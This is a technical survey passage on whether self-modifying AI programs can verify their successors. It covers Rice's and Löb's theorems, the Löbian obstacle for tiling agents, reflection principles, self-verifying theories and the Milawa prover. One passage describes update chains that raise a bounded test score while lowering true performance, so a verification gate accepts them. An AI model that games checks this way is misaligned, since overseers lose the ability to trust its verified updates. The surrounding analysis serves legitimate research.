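A program in this language can evaluate two polynomials and return 1 if their values are equal and 0 if they aren't. It returns 0 on every input exactly when the equation between the two polynomials has no solution in natural numbers. In 1970, Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof that no algorithm can decide, for every such equation, whether it has a solution.

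### Gumbau Mezquita's reply to Melo and colleagues

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that restricting AI to finite systems that halt doesn't make alignment decidable. The argument relies on a theorem Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950, that no algorithm can list all the logical statements that are true in every finite structure. A finite structure is a finite set of objects with relations between them, such as the cells of a memory and what they contain at each moment.

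No algorithm can list all the logical statements that are true in every finite structure. To prove this, we describe a complete run of a program M as a finite grid, with one row for each moment. The first row is M's starting state, each later row follows from the one above it, and the last row shows that M has halted. A logical statement can express these requirements, and some finite grid satisfies it exactly when M halts. Its negation is therefore true in every finite structure exactly when M never halts. If an algorithm could list all the statements that are true in every finite structure, we could use it to confirm that a program never halts, which would solve the halting problem.

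Gumbau Mezquita accepts that an exhaustive search can check any single finite system, but objects that a self-modifying AI might turn into any of infinitely many such systems, so a guarantee has to cover them all, and no algorithm can decide whether it does.

This is essentially the same obstacle as in the program that runs M for t steps, where each run is finite but t has no limit. The theorem therefore counts against Melo and colleagues' claim for systems of unlimited size, but not for a network with L-bit inputs. A self-improver also doesn't necessarily need an algorithm that can settle every statement about all finite systems, because p only has to check q before handing over. If every generation must fit in the same m bits of memory, there are only finitely many possible successors. p may also be able to prove particular statements about systems of every size, such as that merge sort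 correctly sorts lists of any length.

### Preserving safety from one generation to the next

Gumbau Mezquita's other main theorem is about self-modification itself. It treats self-modification as a computable rule that turns any program into its successor, and safety as a property of the function a program computes. The theorem has four conditions:

- The function that the successor computes depends only on the function that the current program computes.
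- A program that loops forever on every input counts as unsafe.
- The successor of such a program is also unsafe.
- At least one safe program has an unsafe successor.

The theorem is that, under these conditions, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the rule preserves its status, meaning that the program and its successor are both safe or both unsafe. By the first condition, whether a program has this property depends only on the function it computes. The program that loops forever has the property, and the safe program in the last condition lacks it, so Rice's theorem applies.

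Gumbau Mezquita concludes that even if we know a program is safe, no algorithm can decide whether its successor will be. The other conclusion is that an algorithm can certify lasting safety only if the system eventually stops changing the function it computes, which would make it a narrow AI and not a general one.

The first conclusion doesn't follow from the theorem. The proof needs programs that might be either safe or stuck in an endless loop, but if we already know a program is safe, we know which case we are in. In Gumbau Mezquita's own example, a program is safe if it halts on every input, and the successor gives the same answer as the original on input 0 and loops forever on all others. No successor is safe, so an algorithm that always answers "unsafe" is always right.

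In a total language, the theorem doesn't apply as stated, because no program loops forever. But some rules still make the next step undecidable. Say a program is safe if it returns 0 on every even number. Suppose the current program is safe and, on each odd number 2t + 1, returns 1 if M halts within t steps and 0 otherwise. The rule produces a successor that returns, on each even number 2t, what the current program returns on 2t + 1. This successor is safe exactly when M never halts. So even when every program halts, p can't change its program by an arbitrary rule and rely on an algorithm to check the result.

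The second conclusion is weaker than it looks, because it allows any change that leaves the function the same. If p produces successors that sort lists faster and faster, every generation computes the same function, so the system has stopped changing by Gumbau Mezquita's definition. Many of the improvements a self-improving program might make are of this kind.

The conclusion is also false for systems whose function does change. Suppose a program is safe if it always returns a number no larger than 50. The rule changes each of the current program's answers as follows:

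- It adds 1 to answers from 0 to 8.
- It turns 9 into 0.
- It turns anything above 9 into 1,000.

This rule satisfies all of the theorem's conditions. A program that loops forever has a successor that does the same, and the safe program that always returns 20 has an unsafe successor that always returns 1,000. If we start with the program that always returns 0, later generations return 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 9, then 0 again. The function never stops changing, yet we can prove in one line that every generation is safe, because the rule always turns a single digit into another single digit.

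A self-improver can use the same method on a larger scale by proving that every program in a set is safe and accepting a successor only if it belongs to that set. Gumbau Mezquita's theorem concerns algorithms that give the right answer for every program, but p has to be right only about the successors it accepts. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) notes that Rice's theorem also leaves open whether an algorithm can settle particular cases.

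Gumbau Mezquita concedes that the theorem "simply does not apply" if a system may make only a small, fixed set of changes, but adds that this sacrifices some of its capacity to improve. However, the set of programs doesn't have to be small. Melo and colleagues' method of building systems from proved parts can produce infinitely many programs that compute infinitely many different functions. But p has to reject any successor that it can't show to be in the set, even a safe one.

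Gumbau Mezquita also argues that any verifier that finishes in finite time can examine only a finite part of a system's behaviour, so a program could behave well on the inputs it examines and badly on all others. This is a serious problem for testing, as the sorting program that contains M shows. But a verifier can read a program's text. Hoyrup's example is a property that concerns infinitely many outputs, yet an algorithm can decide it from the text. Similarly, a proof that merge sort works covers lists of every length.

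A proof checker can be a Loop program and still check proofs about programs in a universal language, if those programs or their authors supply the proofs. This weakens the argument that a supervisor able to check a general AI must itself be a general AI, and so just as hard to check.

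## Can a self-improver certify and enlarge its own class?

If a self-improving program p accepts only successors from a fixed class, its guarantee that they halt depends on a proof that every program in the class halts. Suppose the class is System T, whose programs compute exactly the functions that Peano arithmetic proves total. Peano arithmetic can prove that any given System T program halts, but it can't prove that all of them do.

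### One program at a time or all at once

Harper derives this limit from the diagonal theorem. Let E be the function that takes the code of a System T program and runs it on that code. If Peano arithmetic could prove that every System T program halts, it could also prove that E is total. System T would then have a program for E, which the diagonal theorem rules out. Second-order arithmetic can prove that E is total because it can refer to sets of terms and so handle the terms of all types together.

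If every System T program halts, then Peano arithmetic is consistent. Suppose Peano arithmetic proved 0 = 1. A contradictory theory proves everything, so it would also prove that some number y satisfies y + 1 = 0. Gödel showed how to turn any Peano arithmetic proof that a number with a checkable property exists into a System T program that computes one. If that program halts, it returns a number y for which y + 1 = 0, but no such number exists.

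Peano arithmetic can carry out this whole argument, so if it could also prove that every System T program halts, it would prove its own consistency. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules this out, because a consistent theory cannot prove its own consistency if it contains enough arithmetic and an algorithm can list its axioms.

In a comment on Andrej Bauer's post, Dan Doel used this connection to argue that a total language probably can't contain a self-reducer, since the self-reducer would show that the language's terms normalize. Doel then withdrew part of the argument. A typed self-interpreter like Brown and Palsberg's looks even more like a statement of consistency, yet F-omega has such an interpreter. Using differently typed representations for programs of different types seems to avoid the theorem.

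As in System F, the proof for an individual program defines "well behaved" for each type in the program. A term of type nat is well behaved if it reduces to a numeral. A term of type A → B is well behaved if it turns every well-behaved argument of type A into a well-behaved result of type B. The definition gets longer as the types get more complicated, and no single formula of Peano arithmetic covers every type.

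Given any System T program, a simple algorithm can write out a proof in Peano arithmetic that the program halts. So even if p's only axioms are those of Peano arithmetic, it can prove that its successor q halts, q can do the same for its own successor, and so on. But p can't prove in advance that all its descendants will halt. Peano arithmetic does prove that the algorithm works for every System T program. To conclude that every such program halts, it would also need a reflection principle, in this case the statement that whatever Peano arithmetic proves to halt does halt.

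One solution is for p to use a theory stronger than its programming language. A System T program can check proofs in second-order arithmetic, because checking a proof is easy even if the theory is strong. Second-order arithmetic proves that every System T program halts. Every generation can store this one proof and only has to type-check its successor, so the chain can go on forever without getting weaker.

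However, p can move to a larger class only if its theory can prove that every program in that class halts. It can't move to System F, because second-order arithmetic is too weak to prove that every System F program halts. p also has to assume that second-order arithmetic is right about which programs halt.

### Programs with termination proofs

p could accept any program that comes with a termination proof in some theory S, instead of using a fixed language. This class is also listable, so it misses some total function. A simple program, d, computes one such function. On input n, d finds the n-th correct pair of a program and a proof, runs that program on n and adds 1 to the result.

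If S is right about which programs halt, d halts on every input. But S can't prove this, because d would then be on the list. To accept d, p needs the reflection principle that if S proves a program halts on every input, it does. Adding this principle as an axiom gives a larger class, but that class misses another function.

A more familiar addition is the consistency statement Con(S), that no proof in S ends in 0 = 1. Adding Con(PA), where PA is Peano arithmetic, lets p accept the earlier program that searches the first n proofs in PA and loops forever if it finds a contradiction.

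The consistency statement adds programs to the class, but no new functions. Suppose Peano arithmetic plus Con(PA) proves that a program r halts on every input. Let r′ alternate between running r and searching for a proof of 0 = 1 in Peano arithmetic, and stop as soon as either finishes. Peano arithmetic alone proves that r′ always halts, because r halts if Con(PA) is true and the search succeeds if it is false. Since Peano arithmetic is consistent, the search never succeeds and r′ always gives the same answer as r. Con(PA) lets p use r itself, which takes about half as many steps as r′.

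### Progressions of theories

Whichever statement p adds, it can repeat the step. *Slow and Ordinary Provability for Peano Arithmetic* (2016) defines the simplest progression like this:

T⁰ = T

Tⁿ⁺¹ = Tⁿ + Con(Tⁿ)

By Gödel's second theorem, each theory is strictly stronger than the one before. In 1939 Turing extended such progressions beyond the finite stages. Stage ω combines all the finite ones, stage ω + 1 adds a statement about stage ω, and so on through the ordinals, which continue counting past the natural numbers. A program needs a notation for an infinite stage in order to use it. The notation works like an algorithm for listing the earlier stages, and the choice of notation strongly affects what the infinite stages can prove.

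Solomon Feferman studied a progression that adds a stronger statement at each stage. This is the uniform reflection principle, which covers every formula φ of arithmetic:

For every number x, if T proves φ(x), then φ(x).

It includes the principle about halting programs, so each stage adds new provably total functions. Feferman proved in 1962 that every true statement of arithmetic is provable at some stage, if we start from Peano arithmetic and choose a suitable notation. This suggests that p could eventually certify every program that always halts, just by repeatedly adding reflection principles.

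It can't, because the notations can hide information. A simplified version of the trick uses a program M that never halts to describe a list of axioms. Step t lists the next axiom of Peano arithmetic if M hasn't halted within t steps, and 0 = 1 otherwise. Since M never halts, this lists exactly the axioms of Peano arithmetic. But if we add the statement that the theory described this way is consistent, we can prove that M never halts. p can't verify that the description produces Peano arithmetic without already having verified that M never halts.

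According to *Feferman's completeness theorem* (2024), Turing and Feferman both relied on non-standard definitions of a theory's axioms. For this reason, *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021) argues that such results have limited epistemic significance, as Feferman also thought. Some single paths through the notations lead to every true statement of arithmetic, but no algorithm can follow one. With ordinary notations, p can still add reflection principles and accept more programs at each stage, but it must assume each principle without proof.

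### Löb's theorem and the Löbian obstacle

Martin Löb proved in 1955 that a theory can prove hardly any reflection principles about itself. If S proves "if S proves φ, then φ", then S already proves φ. We can derive this from Gödel's second theorem:

1. Suppose S proves "if S proves φ, then φ".
2. Add "not φ" to S as an axiom. The enlarged theory proves that S doesn't prove φ.
3. If S doesn't prove φ, adding "not φ" to S can't cause a contradiction. The enlarged theory can follow this reasoning, so it proves its own consistency.
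4. By Gödel's theorem, the enlarged theory is inconsistent. So "not φ" contradicts S, which means that S proves φ.

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) applied Löb's theorem to agents that build their successors. They wanted "tiling" agents, which approve the construction of very similar agents with similar goals, so that the pattern repeats like tiles. Suppose a program p takes an action only if it can prove in a theory S that the action is safe, and its successor q would follow the same rule with the same theory. Before building q, p has to prove that q's actions will be safe. By its rule, q will take an action b only if S proves that b is safe. To conclude that b is safe, p needs the statement "if S proves that b is safe, then b is safe". By Löb's theorem, S proves this statement only for actions that it already proves safe.

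So before building q, p would have to check every action q might take. This conflicts with what Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call the Vingean principle, that an agent should be able to approve a successor without predicting exactly what it will do. If p could work out all of q's decisions beforehand, it would have little reason to build q.

A fixed total language avoids the obstacle if p only needs its descendants to halt, because a single theorem shows that they all do. But p also needs them to give the right answers. Suppose q will replace itself with any program that can be proved in S to sort every list. Then p can prove in S that q sorts every list, but it can't prove in S that every replacement q might accept will too.

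### Proposed ways around the obstacle

The simplest way for an agent to certify its successor is to give it a weaker theory than its own. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) describes Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's result as showing that an agent can prove its successor's theory consistent only if that theory is weaker. If p starts with Peano arithmetic plus 100 stages of reflection, and each generation uses one stage fewer, the chain reaches plain Peano arithmetic after 100 generations. Its length is fixed in advance, like that of a chain of Loop programs that must each interpret the next.

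According to *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also give two constructions of infinite sequences of agents. In these sequences, each agent can justify activating the next, and none falls below a chosen level of deductive power.

One way to build such a sequence uses theories S₀, S₁, S₂ and so on. Each Sₙ consists of Peano arithmetic and this principle:

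If none of the first n proofs in standard set theory ends in a contradiction, then whatever Sₙ₊₁ proves is true.

For any particular n, a finite calculation confirms the condition, so each theory proves that the next is reliable. But an argument like the proof of Gödel's second theorem shows that S₀ must also prove that the condition fails for some n, and so that set theory is inconsistent. If set theory is consistent, as nearly all mathematicians believe, S₀'s conclusion is false. A program that searches for a contradiction in set theory would then run forever, although S₀ proves that it halts. A self-improver that relies on S₀ could therefore accept a successor that never halts.

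*Paradoxes of rational agency* proposes that the second agent should only think, while the first keeps control of all actions. The first agent can then consider the second's conclusions one at a time. For a self-modifying program, this might mean rewriting only some parts of its code. For example, p could let q find sorting programs and proofs, but keep its own proof checker and install a program only after checking the proof. But p then can't improve the part it keeps.

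Other researchers changed the logic. LessWrong's *tiling agents* page lists a 2015 draft that uses paraconsistent logic, in which a contradiction doesn't make everything provable. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent if agents can form sentences about their own reasoning. It proposes two weaker logics that avoid the inconsistency and still give a defensible model of human-like knowledge and belief.

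A more radical response is to give up on proof. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* calls logical certainty an illusion, because an agent that relies on proofs still has to assume a probability distribution over the environments it might be in. This is a good objection to proofs that an action will achieve a goal in the world, but a weaker one to proofs that a program halts, because halting depends only on the program's text and on the computer running it correctly.

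In *Understanding Trust* (2025), Demski, Hsia and Rapoport build on Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. They prove that, under certain conditions, an agent that maximises expected utility never strictly prefers to modify itself. For an agent that chooses its whole policy in one calculation, the only condition is that utility depends on what the agent does and not on how it computes its decisions. Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because the agent makes all its decisions at once, so it never has to trust a later version of itself.

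For an agent that makes its decisions one at a time, they first assume that any policy at least as good overall as the agent's own policy also looks at least as good at every decision. They call this a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" about the agent's own decisions, and try to replace it with weaker ones. The condition on utility is also a problem for the self-improver considered here, because it makes q no better than p even if q gives the same answers in half the time.

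Two works from 2026 accept weaker guarantees. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* replaces exact self-verification with approximate trust in a successor over a limited period. Moser and colleagues show that a gate can test every candidate if there are finitely many and it measures a bounded score, such as performance within a fixed number of steps. The gate then accepts only candidates that raise this score, and always finds one if one exists.

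But they also construct a chain of updates in which every step raises the bounded score and lowers the true one. For instance, each generation of a sorting program might sort short lists faster but sort more of the long lists wrongly. If the tests include only short lists, the gate would accept every generation.

Moser and colleagues also prove that their impossibility theorem holds for gates that flip coins, even if the gate may be wrong up to a third of the time. A program without coins could simulate every possible sequence of flips and accept an update if more than half of them lead to acceptance. That program would be a gate that is always right, which the theorem shows is impossible.

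### Theories that prove their own consistency

A theory can always include an axiom asserting its own consistency. Kleene's fixed-point theorem allows us to add this sentence to any theory whose axioms an algorithm can list:

There is no proof of 0 = 1 from these axioms together with this sentence.

The new theory proves its own consistency in one line, so if we start with Peano arithmetic, the new theory is inconsistent by Gödel's second theorem.

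Willard (2001), in *Self-Verifying Axiom Systems, the Incompleteness Theorem and Related Reflection Principles*, found theories that stay consistent with such an axiom. They don't prove that multiplication is total, which means they don't prove that every two numbers have a product. In slides on an early version from 1993, Willard (2020) describes three parts:

- basic axioms in which addition is a total function, but multiplication is only a relation between three numbers
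- axioms that prove every theorem of a base theory, such as Peano arithmetic, that states that all numbers have some checkable property
- a declaration that the whole system is consistent

The theory can therefore still confirm that the multiplication relation holds for 3, 4 and 12, but it has no way to prove that very large numbers exist. Repeatedly doubling 2 adds one binary digit each time, whereas repeatedly squaring it doubles the exponent each time. Gödel's argument requires large numbers to encode proofs about other proofs.

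How much a theory has to give up depends on which proofs its consistency statement covers. Ordinary proofs can use lemmas, so once we have proved A and that A implies B, we can conclude B. Cut-free proofs can't use lemmas this way and may need far more steps to prove the same theorem. Willard's theories can keep addition total if they rule out only cut-free proofs of 0 = 1. To rule out ordinary proofs, they must give up the totality of addition as well. Pavel Pudlák proved that no consistent theory with the basic axioms for addition and multiplication can prove its own consistency for ordinary proofs, and Robert Solovay extended the result to similar theories that prove only that every number has a successor. *A weak set theory that proves its own consistency* (2019) presents a theory of sets that proves its own consistency for ordinary proofs.

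Even these theories can't prove full reflection principles about themselves. Willard's substitute applies only to "tangible" numbers. A number is tangible if some sufficiently larger number exists, for instance one more than twice as large. Under this substitute, a proof in the theory that every number has some property implies that every number up to any tangible x has it. For a self-improver, this would guarantee that q is correct on all inputs of reasonable size.

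But these theories are nearly useless for proving that programs halt. In Kleene's terms, a program halts on x if some number codes a complete record of its computation. A theory that has addition but not multiplication can prove that such a number exists for every x only if the number is at most a fixed multiple of x. The record of a sorting program's computation is usually much longer than the list it sorts, so its code exceeds any fixed multiple of x. A self-improver using such a theory could prove the theory consistent, but it would have to reject ordinary sorting programs and the short Loop program that multiplies two numbers. Willard concedes that the theories are awkward, and presents them as a partial answer to how people can reason with confidence when no conventional theory can assume its own consistency.

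### The Milawa theorem prover

Milawa is a theorem prover that replaced its own proof checker ten times and proved each time that the replacement was safe (Davis and Myreen, 2015, *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound*). It starts from a kernel of 1,700 lines of Lisp, about 800 of which make up the original checker. This checker accepts only proofs written out in full using the logic's basic rules.

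Milawa's logic is also a programming language. It accepts a recursive function only with a termination proof based on a decreasing measure, like those in Lean and Rocq. The measure can be a natural number or any ordinal below ε₀. Gerhard Gentzen used induction up to ε₀ in 1936 to prove Peano arithmetic consistent, so Milawa can accept some functions that Peano arithmetic can't prove total. A new proof checker is an ordinary function in this language, so it always halts.

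A command called "switch" installs a new checker. Before the kernel carries it out, the current checker must have accepted a proof of the fidelity claim:

If the new checker accepts a proof of a formula, then the original checker accepts some proof of the same formula.

This avoids the Löbian obstacle because the claim concerns only which proofs exist, not whether the formulas are true, so Milawa never has to prove that its own logic is reliable. Each claim also refers to the original checker, so the checkers can't gradually depart from the original logic over many replacements.

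The new checkers can't prove anything that the original couldn't, but they allow much shorter proofs. For example, Level 1 takes three lines to derive "B or A" from "A or B", by stating "not A or A" and combining it with "A or B". Level 2 does this in one step. To show the effect, Davis and Myreen built a proof of the same theorem about Milawa's evaluator at each level and measured each proof's size in conses, the ordered pairs from which Lisp builds its data.

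| Level | New rules | Time to build (seconds) | Size (million conses) | Time to check (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic rules of the logic | Failed | – | – |
| 2 | Simple rules for "or" and "not" | 6,238 | 8,289 | 31,451 |
| 3 | Equality and basic functions | 2,879 | 4,310 | 5,323 |
| 4 | Groundwork, mostly for handling clauses | 2,279 | 1,117 | 2,816 |
| 5 | Reasoning from recorded assumptions | 2,157 | 1,049 | 3,120 |
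| 6 | Core method for splitting into cases | 1,482 | 426 | 2,737 |
| 7 | Full case splitting | 768 | 222 | 1,874 |
| 8 | Recorded steps of rewriting | 691 | 171 | 1,430 |
| 9 | Unconditional rewriting | 167 | 129 | 440 |
| 10 | Conditional rewriting | 65 | 58 | 457 |
| 11 | All remaining proof methods | 8 | 27 | 163 |

The attempt at Level 1 failed after using more than 25 gigabytes of memory. Between Level 2 and Level 11, the proof became about 300 times smaller, and the time to check it fell from almost nine hours to under three minutes.

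Milawa needed the intermediate levels because a direct proof that the final checker was safe would have been too large. Even the step to Level 2 took 4,188 theorems and 1.7 gigabytes of proofs, though about 80% of the theorems and definitions came from general libraries. The complete series has 2,081 definitions, 13,563 theorems and 8.4 gigabytes of proof files. On Jitawa, a verified Lisp system that Davis and Myreen wrote for Milawa, the kernel takes five days to check everything.

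Milawa shows that a program can replace even the part that checks its replacements, which the "think but don't act" proposal would keep fixed. But people planned the levels and worked out the proofs, first sketching them in a similar prover called ACL2. The replacements also only made Milawa faster. The same kind of fidelity claim couldn't justify a checker with a new axiom, such as the consistency of Milawa's logic, because the new checker would accept a formula that the original can't prove.

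The evidence that the original kernel is reliable comes from outside Milawa. Davis and Myreen used another prover, HOL4, to show that Milawa's logic is sound, that the kernel follows this logic, and that Jitawa runs the kernel correctly. These results establish that Milawa proves only true statements, whichever new checkers it installs. They still rely on HOL4, on a model of the processor, and on a small unverified program that allocates memory and starts Jitawa.
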